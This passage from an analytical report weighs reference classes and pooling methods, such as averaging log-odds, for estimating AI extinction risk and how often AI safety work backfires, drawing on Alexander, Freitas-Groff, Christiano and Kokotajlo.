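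In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander describes two people who choose different reference classes for AI. One says that none of the hundred major inventions since agriculture killed humanity, so the base rate for AI is about 0%. The other says that a more intelligent species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times in human evolution, and the predecessor died out each time, so the rate is about 100%. With the uniform prior used above for research programmes, the estimates become 1 ÷ 102, or about 1%, and 13 ÷ 14, or about 93%. Alexander argues that anyone who prefers one of these rates needs a reason, and that finding the reason is as hard as thinking about AI in any other way.

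Another weakness of the record of inventions is that it could only have shown 0%, because nobody would be left to count an invention that killed everyone.

The rate at which intelligent species cause extinctions depends on which species count as intelligent. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* collects reference classes for extinction caused by superhuman AI. He started with an estimate that half of all species of very large animals died out soon after humans arrived. Other apes and monkeys seem to have caused no extinctions, so he divided that figure by the number of species in each wider group of intelligent species.

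| Species that count as newly intelligent | Average share of very large animal species that died out after each arrival |
|---|---|
| Humans | 50% |
| The eight great apes | 6.25% |
| About 450 primates | 0.11% |

All of these figures are based on the same extinctions, so two people who agree to use intelligent species as the reference class can still disagree about which figure is right.

These examples concern what AI might do, not whether safety work backfires, so someone could accept either of Alexander's rates and still think that safety work usually helps. But the rates limit how much safety work can change the risk. If the risk of extinction is 93%, a backfire can raise it by at most 7 percentage points, while a success could in principle lower it by 93. If the risk is 1%, a backfire could in principle raise it by 99 points, while a success can lower it by at most one.

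People can also choose a reference class for safety work that suits their argument. A supporter could cite the 0.6% of Chen and colleagues' methods that made the larger of two ten-behaviour runs significantly worse, or the 3.4% for crime prevention. A critic could reply with Microsoft's 33% or the near-even split in medical trials. The range is narrower than 0% to 100%, and the disagreement is easier to resolve. The rates differ partly because they use different comparators and harm thresholds, which both sides can check. Both sides can also collect new cases from AI safety, whereas nobody can collect new cases of a species replacing its predecessor.

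*Multitudinous outside views* objects that choosing a class already requires some idea of which events are similar, so the choice depends on the judgement it was supposed to replace. Freitas-Groff thinks the objection is informative but not very damaging, because some classes are more plausible than others and the spread of rates suggests a reasonable range. Comparing classes also shows which one someone must rely on to reach a high or low figure.

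### Refusing every class

A funder who rejects every reference class must still decide whether to pay for a project, and that decision depends on how likely the project is to backfire. Suppose every project either succeeds or backfires, and a backfire does twice as much harm as a success does good. Paying then makes sense only if the probability of backfire is below one third. A funder who pays without estimating that probability is still acting as if it were below one third.

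Knowing nothing about a project doesn't determine its probability of harm either. Alexander says that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50%, and that anyone with a different figure needs an argument for it. For the statement "this project will do harm", that rule gives 50%. But a project can help, harm or change nothing, and giving each outcome an equal probability makes the probability of harm 33%. As with the book covers, the answer depends on how one divides the possibilities.

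Hájek's argument that every probability is conditional on something also suggests that every event belongs to some class. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock makes the same point with Grexit, Greece's possible departure from the euro in 2015. No country had left the euro before, but a departure would have been a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement and a forced change of currency. Tetlock defends using such classes even for events like the collapse of the Soviet Union. Narayanan and Kapoor, who quote him, reply that those events are far less unusual than extinction.

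Estimates made without an agreed reference class vary widely. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a forecasting tournament in late 2022 in which AI experts and skilled general forecasters tried for months to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the general forecasters put it very close to zero.

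People also tend to think that their own project is special. *Inside outside view* describes an experiment in which students who pictured how, where and when they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. Other students expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before, so the students who had pictured the details made less accurate predictions.

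This is a good reason to distrust a founder who says the usual failure rates don't apply to their project. Defenders of Scared Straight said the same about their newer programmes. But Yudkowsky objects that shopping is a task with many close precedents, and he doubts that the lesson extends to predictions twenty years ahead. The experiment shows that people neglect good base rates, but it doesn't show that a poor base rate beats a careful argument.

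### Christiano on his own research

In a forum discussion, someone asked Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, to imagine that in 100 years it is clear that his research was bad for the long-term future, and to say what happened. He said he might have crowded out better researchers or persuaded people of wrong conclusions. His work might have made irresponsible projects look respectable or made people less worried about alignment. It might also have brought dangerous AI closer by making systems more useful and so more tempting to build.

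He added that probably half of all well-intentioned actions make the world worse in the end, because of the same unpredictable side effects that Greaves describes. Christiano made this remark while arguing that people worry too much about doing harm, and out of context it could be mistaken for a 50% base rate for AI safety. He thought a serious effort to do good is much more likely to change nothing than to do harm on balance, and that estimates of large downsides usually rest on a big quantitative mistake, since changing the world a lot takes a lot of effort.

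The two remarks are compatible because, as Greaves argues, random side effects don't lower an act's expected value. The 50% figure is also a guess about actions in general, and Christiano offered no count to support it.

His argument about faster AI progress is based on shares of effort. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 people work on AI capabilities and 100 on safety. A safety researcher who accidentally helped capabilities as much as a full-time capabilities researcher would add 0.01% to capabilities effort and 1% to safety effort. The research would do net harm only if adding 1% to capabilities did more than 100 times as much harm as adding 1% to safety did good.

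Another participant replied that if safety researchers are right about AI, they may understand things that most of the field does not, so one of them could speed up capabilities as much as many ordinary researchers. If one safety researcher sped up capabilities as much as 50 ordinary ones, the ratio in the example would fall from 100 to 2. The disagreement is about how original safety researchers' ideas are, and a backfire rate from medicine or crime prevention can't settle it.

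Christiano made exceptions for people who seek political power or try to undermine other people's plans, and he was sympathetic to much greater caution in biosecurity, where it seems easier to make things worse than better. He also thought that the average project in the world does fairly large harm relative to its good. His optimism therefore applies more to careful research than to lobbying for a treaty.

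### Naming the method

Some of these disputes arise because people use the same words for different methods. Daniel Kokotajlo complains about this in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021). The "outside view" originally meant reference class forecasting, but by 2021 he had heard people use it for extending a trend, deferring to experts, adjusting for a suspected bias and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He listed one well-known model of AI progress both among the things people call the outside view and among the things they call the inside view. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class.

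Kokotajlo worries that the good record of reference class forecasting lends credibility to these other methods. He asks people to stop using the phrase and say which method they mean. He describes an analogy as a reference class with lower standards, since it may involve fewer cases and weaker similarities.

By that standard, most of the matches in the previous section between AI safety work and older fields are analogies. They can help identify what could go wrong, but not how often it would. Only the record of training methods comes close to a reference class. An official could reasonably watch for risk trade-offs in a pause because it resembles other precautionary regulation. But it would be a mistake to conclude from the 4.5% figure that a pause is probably safe, because that figure doesn't measure how often even precautionary regulations are mistaken.

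One reviewer argues that Kokotajlo's post goes too far, because people misuse many useful words and the phrase still marks a real distinction. The reviewer would rather people be more specific when it matters. Kokotajlo called this sensible but stood by his stronger advice. Another reader finds it helpful to keep both terms, one for reasoning from patterns and one for reasoning from mechanisms. For estimates of how often safety work backfires, the milder advice seems sufficient, as long as anyone who quotes a percentage also says which cases it came from.

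### One prediction and many

Roth and Tolbert's method for settling disagreements between two prediction models, described above with the hospital example, shows where a reference class can do the most for safety work. The number of cases it needs grows roughly as

n ≈ √E × ln(1/δ) ÷ ε^3.5

Here E is the models' initial squared error, δ is the chance that the procedure fails, and ε is both the gap allowed between the models' predictions and the share of cases allowed to exceed it. With E = 0.1 and δ = ε = 0.05, Roth and Tolbert get about 34,000 cases. Two models would then agree to within 5 percentage points on 95% of cases.

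Microsoft runs about three times that many website tests in a year. By the same formula, the 1,601 methods that Chen and colleagues' agents tried would allow agreement to within about 12 points on 88% of cases. This estimate is rough because the formula leaves out constant factors. If AI companies recorded the effect of every safety method they tried, they could probably build a reference class large enough for routine decisions about training.

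The method can't produce a base rate for a single treaty or pause, so an organisation may have good base rates for its technical work and none for its policy work.

### Pooling several classes

A forecaster who can't choose between classes could average them. Freitas-Groff did this to estimate the risk of extinction from AI, in what he calls a rough, non-academic exercise. He weighted classes equally by default, gave less weight to those that largely repeated each other, and sometimes made exceptions when he thought one class was especially relevant. He gave the most weight to the arrival of intelligent species.

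He calculated the averages in two ways, as ordinary weighted averages and as averages of log-odds. The log-odds method turns each probability p into ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), takes the weighted average and converts the result back into a probability. For extinction within 50 years, the ordinary average was 3.75% and the log-odds average about 0.03%, more than a hundred times lower. The log-odds method gives very small probabilities much more influence.

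The same method can pool three backfire rates from this report: 3.4% for crime prevention, 33% for website changes and 50% for new medical treatments.

| Weights for crime prevention, websites and medicine | Average of log-odds | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 21% | 29% |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 10% | 19% |
| 20%, 20%, 60% | 31% | 37% |

Changing the weights alone can triple the log-odds result, and nobody has a rule for choosing them. The figure will be low for someone who thinks safety work is mostly like crime prevention and high for someone who thinks it is like testing new drugs. With pooling, people argue over weights instead of which class to use, though neither side can completely ignore the other's class.

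A class with a rate of exactly 0% would pull the pooled figure down to 0% however small its weight, because the log-odds of zero are minus infinity. Freitas-Groff replaced zeros with the next lowest value. Adding a fourth class with no recorded backfires to the equally weighted pool, and counting it as 3.4%, would lower the result from 21% to 14%.

A bigger problem is that the three rates use different thresholds for harm and different comparators. The 3.4% and 33% rates include only statistically significant harm, while the 50% rate includes every worse result. The estimates above allow a partial correction for the difference in thresholds.

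| What counts as a backfire | Crime prevention | Websites | Medicine | Pooled with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed definitions, as above | 3.4% | 33% | 50% | 21% |
| Significant harm only | 3.4% | 33% | 5% | 9% |
| Any harm, however small | 19% | 50% | 50% | 38% |

Making the definitions agree changes the result as much as changing the weights does, and we can't determine from the 21% figure which definition or weights to use. No group of past interventions has a backfire rate of 21%, so nobody can check the figure against a record, as they could with a rate from a single class.

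The pooled figures can still show when the choice of weights affects a decision. By the formula used above for aid projects, a project with a 10% backfire rate is worth funding if the average backfire is less than about nine times as large as a success. At 31%, the limit is a little over two times. Whichever weights are right, a funder who thinks backfires and successes are about the same size can fund the project, and one who thinks backfires are 20 times as large should decline it. The weights matter between the two limits, but if harm has a heavy tail, the size of the average backfire is even harder to estimate than how often backfires happen.
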